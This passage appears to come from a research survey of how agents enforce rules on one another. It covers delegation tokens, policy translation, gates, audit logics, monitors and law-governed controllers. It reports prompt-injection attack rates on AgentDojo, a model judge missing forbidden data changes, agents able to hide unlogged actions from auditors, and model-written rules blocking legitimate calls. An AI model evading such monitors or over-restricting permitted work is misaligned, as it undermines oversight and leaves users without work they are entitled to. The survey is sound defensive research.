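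AgenticRei sends messages between agents through the same checkpoint as tool calls. However, all five published example policies cover actions such as reading, exporting and paying, not messages. The designers had not yet connected the prototype to a real protocol for agent messages or run it on any benchmark, and they simulated the checks on signed credentials. In preliminary measurements, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds.

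### Passing on a limited permission

AgentCap comes closest to letting one agent bind another. Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, replace an agent's standing access to its tools with short-lived signed tokens, each for one kind of action. Here are two parts of a banking policy, slightly adapted:

```
grant send_money {
  action: write
  resource: "bank_account/transfers"
  intent: [pay_bill, send_payment]
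  requires: [get_balance]
  ttl: 30s
  budget: 1
  bound_params: [recipient]
}
delegation supervisor_to_worker {
  max_depth: 3
  from: type(supervisor)
  to: type(worker)
}
```

To send money, an agent must state one of the two listed purposes and already hold a token for checking the balance. The recipient's name must come from a source that the policy's author trusts, such as the user's request. The agent then gets a token that allows one transfer within 30 seconds. A gateway in front of the tool checks the token again before the transfer goes through.

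The second part lets a supervisor agent pass some of its authority to a worker. Let a be the action, r the resource, b the number of calls left, e the expiry time and d the number of further times that agents may pass the token on. The worker's token, marked with primes, must satisfy

```
a′ = a    r′ = r    b′ ≤ b    e′ ≤ e    d′ < d
```

A supervisor that is allowed to read a file three times in the next 30 seconds could let a worker read it once in the next ten seconds, but could not let the worker write to it. The supervisor can also attach a "behavioural bound", written in the policy language as a sequence of steps. The supervisor, itself an agent, therefore sets limits on the worker, and the gateway enforces them.

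These limits resemble the conditions that Amy could attach to her authorisation in JustAct, because they bind the worker only when it uses what the supervisor gave it. They are narrower, though, because a supervisor can't restrict what a worker does with its own tokens, whereas Amy's error rule could exclude facts that came from other agents' messages. AgentCap handles withdrawal better than JustAct, because tokens soon expire and the gateway checks whether anyone has revoked a token at any point in the chain of delegation.

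The policy's author still decides which types of agent may delegate to which, and delegation works only within one session. Suresh and Gao leave delegation between independently run agents for future work.

Before deployment, a separate tool checks whether one agent could hold both permissions in each pair the policy defines, and looks for combinations that would let an agent read sensitive data and send it outside. In a customer-service policy with eight permissions, it classified all 28 pairs and found six that the policy prohibits. It also found that no agent could delete a customer record, because the permission to do so required another that the policy didn't allow an agent to hold with it. Slick has no comparable tool, so people writing policies in it would have to notice such a conflict themselves.

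On AgentDojo, AgentCap reduced the attack success rate from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. The agents also completed fewer ordinary tasks, by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points respectively. Suresh and Gao ran each condition only once, so they can't say how much these figures vary between runs. In separate scripted scenarios, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to extend delegated authority or use it in another session. Nine attempts are too few to establish a failure rate, but this result is to be expected because the delegation rules are simple.

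Suresh and Gao also tested Progent, a system in which the agent's own model writes a policy for each task from the user's request, and ordinary software enforces it. With GPT-4o, agents completed fewer ordinary tasks under Progent than under AgentCap (68.0% compared with 78.4%), often because the generated rules blocked legitimate calls that the model hadn't anticipated. Progent's model restricts only its own agent, but the result suggests that models would also write overly restrictive rules for one another.

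The table compares the four systems.

| System | Who writes the rules | What the rules can control between agents | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega | Agent suppliers, developers and users | Whom an agent may contact and what it may request | 39.8 ms |
| FORGE | Users, by hand or with a language model's help | Who may query whom, and what answers may reveal or depend on | Median under 1 ms |
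| AgenticRei | Organisations | Messages in principle, though no published example does so | Under 10 ms |
| AgentCap | Developers, with some limits set by delegating agents | Who may delegate to whom, and how much | Under 0.2 ms |

The times come from different machines and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the systems. All are short compared with the time a language model takes to respond. FORGE's time comes from customer-service tests, and a rule that requires a call to a language model would take much longer.

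### When the rule itself is wrong

A checkpoint enforces a badly written rule as strictly as a good one. This matters because requirements start out in the ordinary language of privacy laws, contracts and staff handbooks. FORGE's users can ask a language model to translate such a text into Datalog. Palumbo and colleagues point out that the translation has no formal guarantee, since the model may drop a condition or add one. They recommend checking that at least one rule covers each requirement and that the text justifies each rule.

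*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured how often the translation goes wrong. It used two policies from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customers' requests for an airline and a retailer. A language model translated each clause five times. The model had to choose conditions from a fixed vocabulary the team had prepared and name the tools that each rule restricts.

One retail clause required the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. The rule also blocked the two tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past it.

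NOMOS catches such errors without another language model. For each condition, a table lists the tools that can satisfy it. If a rule blocks one of those tools until the condition holds, NOMOS removes that tool from the rule. It also rejects conditions that no available tool can satisfy, and it removes a tool from a rule if the rule depends on information that the tool doesn't receive. If a rule requires the customer's confirmation, NOMOS applies it only to tools that change data. Finally, it keeps the rules that appeared in most of the five translations.

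| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate rules from five translations | 79 | 53 |
| Candidates with structural defects | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |
| Rules in the final policy | 10 | 5 |
| Data changes that broke the policy, without the rules | 66.3% | 30.8% |
| Data changes that broke the policy, with the rules | 2.6% | 6.9% |
| Refusals that a separate set of rules confirmed | 228 of 228 | 153 of 159 |

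Most of the candidates that disappear are duplicates. The team wrote a separate set of reference rules by hand to count violations, so the count didn't rely on NOMOS's own output. But the same people prepared the vocabulary and wrote the reference rules, so a misreading common to both wouldn't show up. The reference rules also don't cover every sentence of the policies. In retail, 21 of the 40 remaining violations fell under two clauses that the translation had missed entirely.

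A rule can pass all these checks and still misstate the policy it was translated from. In a trial on telephone customers, the policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The translated rule forbade requesting payment while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should do it. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying recorded conversations, in which the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful cases. This method needs records of agents doing the job properly, which two organisations that have just begun to work together won't have.

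Some disagreements have no technical solution. When the team had another language model review 160 data changes, its judgements differed from the reference rules on 77 of them. It was plainly wrong about 30, but 43 depended on how the policy was read. One question, for example, was whether a customer who says yes once, after an agent announces several changes, has confirmed all of them. If so, the airline agents' violation rate without rules drops from 66.3% to 36.8%. A company can settle such a question for itself, but if the hospital's agent wrote the rule and the institute's agent had to follow it, the two organisations would first have to agree on what it meant.

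Palumbo and colleagues tested translated policies for the same two businesses with three language models. Agents completed 81.5% of airline tasks with FORGE's rules and 74.7% without them. For retail tasks, the rates were 87.4% and 86.3%. Enforcing rules therefore doesn't have to lower the success rate when breaking a rule already counts as failing the task.

### Gates that made no significant difference

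Im (2026) had a less encouraging result in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, which tested "gates", safeguards that intervene before an agent changes data. Im ran 2,160 customer-service conversations on tau2-bench, covering 90 tasks with two models. A quarter of the conversations had no gates, and the rest had one of three combinations of them. Without gates, agents changed data when they should have refused in 11.1% of conversations. No combination reduced this rate significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

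Each gate used a small language model, not formal rules, to judge from a summary of the evidence whether the change was acceptable. In one combination, the gate only recorded its objection and let the change go ahead. In another, the agent could revise its action twice, after which the last version went ahead regardless. Only the third combination could block a change. The study therefore doesn't test rule-based checkpoints like those of FORGE or AgentCap, and much of it doesn't test blocking.

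The lack of a significant effect also doesn't prove that the gates had no effect. In retail, only 0.8% of conversations without gates contained a forbidden change, or about two out of 240, so the gates had almost nothing to prevent. The airline's rate was 19.3%, which left much more room for improvement.

Im found that the gates probably rejected valid requests because the summaries left out whether the customer had been authenticated and what state the order was in. A rule engine with perfect rules would also have gone wrong on those summaries. FORGE's guarantee therefore depends on the monitor intercepting every relevant action and receiving facts that describe events correctly.

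NOMOS achieved large reductions on the same benchmark. It applied explicit rules to facts from tool results and customers' messages, and it could always refuse. This design probably explains much of the difference, but the two studies counted different things. Yu and colleagues checked each change against particular clauses, while Im counted changes in tasks that required no changes.

The study gives stronger evidence about how to judge such experiments. Human reviewers identified 11 forbidden changes in a sample of 120 conversations. The standard language-model judge passed all 11, even though it was given the policy. A simple program caught all of them by comparing whether a change should have happened with whether one did. Tests of whether agents keep to one another's rules should therefore check what the agents did, and not rely on a model's judgement of the conversation.

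### What agents would need in order to bind their peers

Suppose the hospital's agent wants the institute's agent to obtain Amy's consent before each reading. All four systems could enforce a rule like that if the person in charge wrote it, but the hospital's agent would have no standard way to propose it. FORGE requires a complete policy before the agents start work. AgentCap compiles its policy in advance, and its agents can add only the limits that delegation allows.

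The agents would need a way to submit rules while they are working, signed by the agents that wrote them. They would also need a procedure for accepting rules, because otherwise an agent misled by a planted instruction could impose rules on all the others. JustAct's agreements are one such procedure. The hospital and the institute could let their agents draft an agreement and leave the final decision to people.

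The agents would also have to stop later rules from undoing earlier ones. Joshi and colleagues list a version of this problem as open, in which a subordinate authority must be able to extend a parent authority's rules without overriding them. Slick's error rules partly solve it. They can stop the institute's agent from forging Amy's consent, except through the loophole for unknown facts, while still letting it add rules of its own.

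Each of the four systems also relies on a checkpoint that one operator controls. Two organisations would have to share a checkpoint or run one each. With its own checkpoint, the hospital could require a JustAct payload before releasing a scan, but it would know much less about what happens at the institute. Omega could help here because it produces signed reports on the software, model and policy behind a result. Bodea and colleagues used a proof tool to verify the protocol for these reports, but the prototype they measured still lacked the hardware barrier between the agents and the checkpoint.

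The translation checks would need to cover rules written by several agents. NOMOS mostly examines rules one at a time, and Yu and colleagues give an example of two rules that pass separately but block each other. One rule restricts the tool that the other needs. Such conflicts would probably be more common among agents that write rules without seeing one another's plans. AgentCap's analysis of whole policies is a better model for checking these combined rules, though it works on a much simpler language than Slick.

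Language models might suit JustAct well in one respect. A model could propose the combination of statements that an actor needs to justify an action, and the Slick interpreter could check it. If the hospital's server ran that check before releasing any data, an invalid proposal would only lead to a refusal.

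## What can such rules guarantee about a peer's behaviour?

Suppose an agreement between the hospital and Dan's institute requires Amy's consent before anyone reads her X-rays. The hospital might expect three things from it:

- Everyone who examines a reading by Dan reaches the same verdict on whether it was permitted.
- If Dan reads the scans without permission, somebody finds out.
- Dan can't read the scans without permission.

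These guarantees rest on different assumptions, and a system can provide one without the others. Slick and JustAct are designed to provide a common verdict, but they rely on others to build the logs and checkpoints needed for detection and prevention.

### The same verdict from every observer

In JustAct, whether an action was permitted depends only on the action and the configuration in which the actor took it. It makes no difference who does the checking, so Dan can predict what a future auditor will conclude. This requires four conditions:

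- Digital signatures, or something equivalent, show who wrote each message.
- All auditors evaluate policies in exactly the same way. The Rocq proofs don't ensure this, because they leave the evaluation function undefined.
- The auditors share a record of which agreements were in force when Dan acted and which messages the authors had issued by then.
- The auditors can read the whole payload.

They don't have to trust Dan or one another.

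Letting agents read the whole payload can conflict with confidentiality. If a payload contains patients' names, *JustAct* suggests having the audit done by a third party that the hospital trusts to keep the names secret and the other agents trust to judge correctly. The other agents then rely on the third party's judgement instead of checking the action themselves.

Even when all four conditions hold, the rules guarantee only that the auditors will reach the same verdict. The auditors may all agree that Dan had no permission, but only after he has published the scans. They also can't judge a reading they don't know about.

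### Finding a breach afterwards

The early system that relies only on audits shows what one can prove about detection. Cederquist, Corin and colleagues, in *An Audit Logic for Accountability*, assume that agents always get access when they ask for it and may later have to justify what they did. A justification is a formal proof that the agent had the necessary permission, and software can check it. In the hospital case, an audit could go like this:

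1. The hospital creates a scan. It can conclude from this that it owns the scan, and an owner may derive any policy about its own data.
2. The hospital sends Dan the policy `read(dan, scan)`.
3. Dan reads the scan. When an auditor asks him to justify this, he cites the hospital's message, because the logic lets an agent rely on any policy that another agent has sent him.
4. The auditor asks the hospital to justify sending the message. The hospital cites its creation of the scan, which needs no justification.

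If Carl, who has no rights over the scan, had sent Dan the same policy, Dan would still pass the audit and Carl would fail it. The logic correctly identifies Carl as responsible, but Dan would still have seen Amy's scan. Under a JustAct agreement that requires Amy's authorisation, Carl's message would not have been enough to permit Dan's access.

Policies can also have conditions and obligations. Dan's permission to read the scan might come with an obligation to delete it within 30 days. If the deadline has passed and his log doesn't record a deletion, he fails the audit. The audit logic can therefore treat a failure to act as a breach, which JustAct can't do.

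Cederquist and colleagues prove that every audit ends. They also show that an agent who follows an honest strategy will pass any audit, whoever conducts it. Before acting, such an agent checks that it can derive the permission it needs, carries out any obligations, and logs the action along with the conditions that made it permissible. The agent needs this record because conditions change. If Dan may read a file only between 4:00 and 4:30 and doesn't log the reading, he can't prove later that he read it in time.

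This result protects honest agents from false accusations, but it doesn't ensure that auditors catch dishonest ones. The auditor's evidence lies somewhere between two extremes:

```
Dan's own log   ⊆   the evidence   ⊆   everything that happened
```

If Dan reads a scan without logging it and nobody else observes the reading, it never becomes evidence. So Dan has good reason to log the actions he is permitted to take and hide the rest. By default, only the sender and the recipient observe a message, so they can hide it together.

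Reliable detection therefore needs records that Dan can't avoid or alter. The audit logic assumes secure logs and trustworthy certificates for conditions such as a person's age, but its implementation only checks proofs. JustAct's prototype logs every event, which is easy because all its agents run on one machine.

The agents also need a way to respond to a breach. *JustAct* suggests excluding the offender from future work, ignoring its statements, or helping others audit it sooner. These responses could deter an institute that will want more data later, but probably not one that already has all the data it wanted.

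### What a monitor can prevent

Preventing a breach requires a mechanism that can block Dan's access to the scans. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* works out what can be enforced by a monitor that observes a program's steps and can stop the program before a forbidden one. The monitor has no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances. Firewalls and most of the protection in operating systems work this way.

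Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, and any violation must be beyond repair after a finite number of steps. More exactly, let Γ be the set of acceptable runs of a program, and let σ[..i] be the first i steps of a run σ. Then Γ is a safety property if, for every run σ:

```
if σ is not in Γ, there is a step i such that
σ[..i] followed by τ is not in Γ, for every continuation τ
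```

The monitor observes only the current run, so it has to judge that run on its own. It can't accept a bad beginning on the chance that the program will make up for it later, because the program might stop there. It also has to reject a bad run within a finite number of steps.

For example, a monitor can ensure that a program sends no messages after reading a file. It only has to record whether the program has read a file and, if it has, stop the program when it tries to send a message.

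A monitor can't ensure that a seller who has taken a customer's money provides the service. It can stop the seller from doing anything else first, but the seller can do nothing. However long the customer has waited, the seller could still provide the service, so no finite part of the run is enough to establish a violation.

Adding a deadline to a deletion requirement doesn't make it enforceable by a monitor. If the institute must delete a scan within 30 days, a scan that still exists on day 31 is a definite violation, so the requirement is a safety property. But the monitor can't enforce it, because it can stop the program but not the passage of time. Schneider makes the same point about a rule that limits how many seconds anyone may wait for a resource. A monitor can enforce that rule if the limit is in program steps instead of seconds, because it can stop the program from taking more steps.

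A monitor also cannot enforce limits on information flow exactly. Suppose Dan publishes a summary of his study. Whether it reveals anything about Amy depends partly on what it would have contained if her scans had been different, but a monitor observes only what actually happened. It could enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding Dan to publish anything after reading the scans, but that would also block harmless summaries.

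A monitor can enforce JustAct's permission test, because an action without a valid payload is a definite breach as soon as it occurs. But a hospital server that enforces the test has to see every request, be able to refuse it, and be safe from tampering by Dan. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that a rule about sending has to cover them all.

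Monitors combine well, since a program that passes several of them satisfies all their policies. The hospital and the institute could each run one, but the hospital's monitor can't observe what happens to a scan on the institute's computers.

### A controller beside each agent

Law-Governed Interaction (LGI) extends the idea of a monitor to a whole group of agents. Minsky and Ungureanu, in *Law-Governed Interaction*, give each agent a controller, a trusted program that handles all the messages the agent exchanges with the group. Every controller applies the same set of rules, called the law. A message from Bob to a database passes through Bob's controller and then the database's controller. Bob's controller attaches a hash of the law, a short code computed from its text, and the database's controller accepts the message only if the hash matches that of its own law.

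In the main example, each client of a database has a query budget. When a client sends a query, its controller checks the budget in the controller's own records. If the budget is positive, the controller reduces it by one and forwards the query. Otherwise it does nothing. With a budget of one, Bob could read Amy's data only once. JustAct can't ensure this because it checks each action separately.

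Joining the group is voluntary, but clients of a database that accepts only messages under the law have little choice but to join. LGI resembles error rules, which also bind agents through something they want from others. But LGI has one law for the whole group, and members can't attach rules of their own. It would make more sense to use LGI to enforce a JustAct agreement than to replace one. Each controller would test a payload before forwarding a request.

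LGI's controllers can also act on their own initiative, so they can enforce some duties that a monitor can't enforce just by stopping programs. One version of the law requires clients to return unused budgets. If a client sends no query for ten seconds, its controller sets the budget to zero and sends the unused amount to the agent that distributes budgets. The client doesn't have to cooperate, because the budget exists only in the controller's records. But if Dan misses a deadline, a controller could only end his access to further scans. It couldn't delete the X-ray he already has on the institute's disk.

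Minsky and Ungureanu acknowledge that LGI regulates only messages and cannot observe what agents do internally. *Bracing Heterogeneous Distributed Systems via Built-in Frameworks* (Minsky, 2014) introduces a later architecture that also controls messages without examining the components' code, so it presumably has the same limitation.

The delay depends on where the controllers run. Minsky and Ungureanu estimated it by assuming that a message between distant sites takes 100 milliseconds and that a controller takes one millisecond to apply the law, though their prototype took 3.5 milliseconds. The table shows the total times under their assumptions.

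| Where the law is applied | Total time for the message | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers on the agents' own machines | about 102 ms | The agents' owners could tamper with them |
| Controllers at distant sites run by a trusted authority | about 302 ms | Both sides have to trust the authority |
| One central coordinator | about 202 ms | A failure or overload affects everyone |

By the same estimates, a central coordinator becomes overloaded at more than 500 messages per second. If every agent has its own controller and traffic is spread evenly among them, the limit is 500 messages per second times the number of agents.

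The arrangement with the least overhead is also the least secure. Minsky and Ungureanu were mainly concerned with accidental violations, such as those caused by programming errors. To stop deliberate ones, they recommend running certified controllers on certified machines and digitally signing the messages between them. An extra 200 milliseconds would hardly matter to a researcher who wants an X-ray, but it would probably be much harder to find someone whom both the hospital and the institute trust to run the controllers. JustAct's designers mostly avoid that problem by leaving open how the rules are enforced.

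### The search for a valid payload

An honest agent has to find a valid payload before it can act. JustAct acknowledges that this search can be very large, especially if the agent also has to work out which new statements to request from its peers.

In a language without `not` or error rules, Bob could simply include every statement he had, since none of them could do any harm. In Slick, a statement that provides one fact he needs may clash with another. Suppose the agreement contains these rules, together with similar ones for `clause2`:

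```
error if X is on and X is off.
clause1 if a is on.
clause1 if b is off.
bob reads data1 if clause1 and clause2.
```

Suppose also that other agents have issued `a is on.`, `a is off.` and the same pair for every other letter, each as a separate statement. To read the data, Bob has to choose on or off for each letter so that every clause holds. This is the Boolean satisfiability problem, for which all known methods take exponential time in the worst case. An agreement written in Slick can therefore make a valid choice very hard to find, even though checking Bob's final choice is easy.

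Real agreements need not be this awkward, and *JustAct* proposes several ways to keep the search small:

- Agents can choose a simpler policy language.
- A system can restrict what agents may do. If everyone knows that only Amy, Bob and Dan run tasks, nobody has to consider other workers.
- An agreement can show actors where to look. In the hospital case study, only a task's driver may define its inputs and outputs, so anyone who wants to read data through one of Amy's tasks knows that the payload needs a statement from Amy.
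- Actors can use existing tools, such as the answer-set solver Clingo.

Clingo seems a good choice because solvers of its kind can often handle large satisfiability problems, but the designers leave its use to future work.

An agent that can't find a payload can always follow the rules by doing nothing. The difficulty of finding one falls on honest agents, because Dan can act without a payload if he is willing to break the rules and no checkpoint stops him.

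### Forwarding a confidential statement

JustAct's policies restrict only actions, and forwarding a message doesn't count as one, so an agent can forward any message it has. In the hospital case study, SURF was therefore free to forward the statement that named three patients. The hospital can't prevent this by adding an error rule to the statement, because error rules have an effect only in a payload, and forwarding doesn't require a payload.

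*JustAct* proposes extending agreements and permissions to communication, so that sending information without permission would be a violation. The designers don't yet know how to do this without giving agents too much to work out. One difficulty is that the payload used to justify sending a confidential statement might itself contain confidential statements.

In the audit logic, sending a policy is already an action that needs justification. If the hospital's statement were a policy in that system, SURF would need permission to send it to Dan. But an auditor would find out about the message only if SURF or Dan reported it or somebody else had observed it. LGI's controllers could block the message on the channels they control, but they couldn't stop SURF from reading the names out over the telephone. For now, the hospital can best protect itself by including less confidential information in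 its statements.

### Hiding private facts from the actor

SURF had to see the patients' names to check that its payload contained enough consent. JustAct lets the hospital hide a statement from everyone who doesn't need it, but the actor, here SURF, does. *JustAct* discusses three ways to avoid this.

The simplest option is to leave the details out. The hospital could check each patient's consent in its own records and then state only that consent is sufficient. This is always possible, but an auditor can no longer trace the permission back to the patients and has to trust the hospital's summary.

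Alternatively, a trusted third party could look at the details. The hospital could propose an action to SURF without revealing the contents of the sensitive statements, and SURF would have to trust that the action is permitted. An auditor would still need to see those contents. A program on secure hardware could do the checking instead, taking the whole action as input and revealing only whether it was permitted.

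The third approach uses cryptography, which could let agents check a policy without seeing it. There are several methods:

- Homomorphic encryption makes it possible to calculate with encrypted data. An auditor could work out whether an action was permitted without decrypting the payload.
- A zero-knowledge proof convinces others that a claim is true without revealing the evidence. The hospital could prove to SURF that an action is permitted without showing it the patients' names.
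- In multi-party computation, several agents calculate a result together while each keeps its own data secret.

Researchers have applied each method to languages like Datalog. None is ready to use with JustAct, because someone would first have to express Slick's policies in a form that suits the cryptography. The extra computation would also slow auditing.

Curie, a system for sharing medical data between organisations, already uses cryptography in this way. According to *JustAct*, a hospital using Curie can make sharing depend on whether the data meet a threshold for differential privacy, a mathematical measure of how little a result reveals about any one person. Curie checks this on encrypted data, so the hospital gets the decision without exposing the data, which JustAct can't reproduce.

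Curie's policies express local requirements and are distributed in advance. In the case study, St. Antonius delegated authority to SURF while the system was running, which Curie's users can't do. JustAct's designers would like to combine the two systems, but they don't know whether a language can be rich enough for such delegation and still simple enough for the cryptography.

Even a perfect proof that the hidden messages form a valid payload wouldn't show that the patients had really consented.

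### What a valid payload leaves open

A signature shows who made a statement but doesn't show that the statement is true. If a clerk misread a form, St. Antonius could wrongly state that a patient had consented, and every auditor would accept a payload that relied on that statement. Cederquist and colleagues partly address this by requiring certified evidence for conditions, such as a driving licence as proof of age. Certificates help where a reliable issuer exists, but the issuer can still be wrong. Some errors will also be discovered too late for the discovery to help, because JustAct has no way to withdraw a statement.

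A policy also covers only what its effects describe. The JustAct prototype has two kinds of effect, reading and writing a piece of data. Once Dan has legitimately read an X-ray, he could show it to a colleague, photograph the screen or use it to train a model, all without a payload. An agreement can forbid such uses, but the software won't detect a breach unless somebody connects those events to the policy.

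The agreement itself may be badly designed. In the hospital case study, the printed rules allow Dan to read the patient records by leaving out the hospital's claim to control them. All auditors would agree, correctly, that the rules permitted his action. The same is true of a policy that passes only because `error` is unknown. The guarantee of a common verdict makes such mistakes harder to dispute afterwards, since Dan can show that he followed the agreement exactly. Agents should therefore test an agreement against hostile actors, as well as the cases they have in mind, before they accept it.

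Somebody has to be able to change the agreements, and that power can be used to override every error rule. Whoever can add an agreement with no rules in it can let everyone justify any action. Whoever can remove all the agreements can forbid every new action, as the administrator did in the case study after suspecting a leak. JustAct does not specify who has this power. The hospital can be sure that new agreements won't change the verdict on past actions, but it has no such assurance about future actions.

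The agents could require everyone's signature for any change, but then a single absent member could block an emergency stop. It might be better to let any member suspend the agreements but to require everyone's approval for new ones. A malicious member could still halt the whole group's work, but couldn't give itself access to Amy's X-rays by changing the rules.
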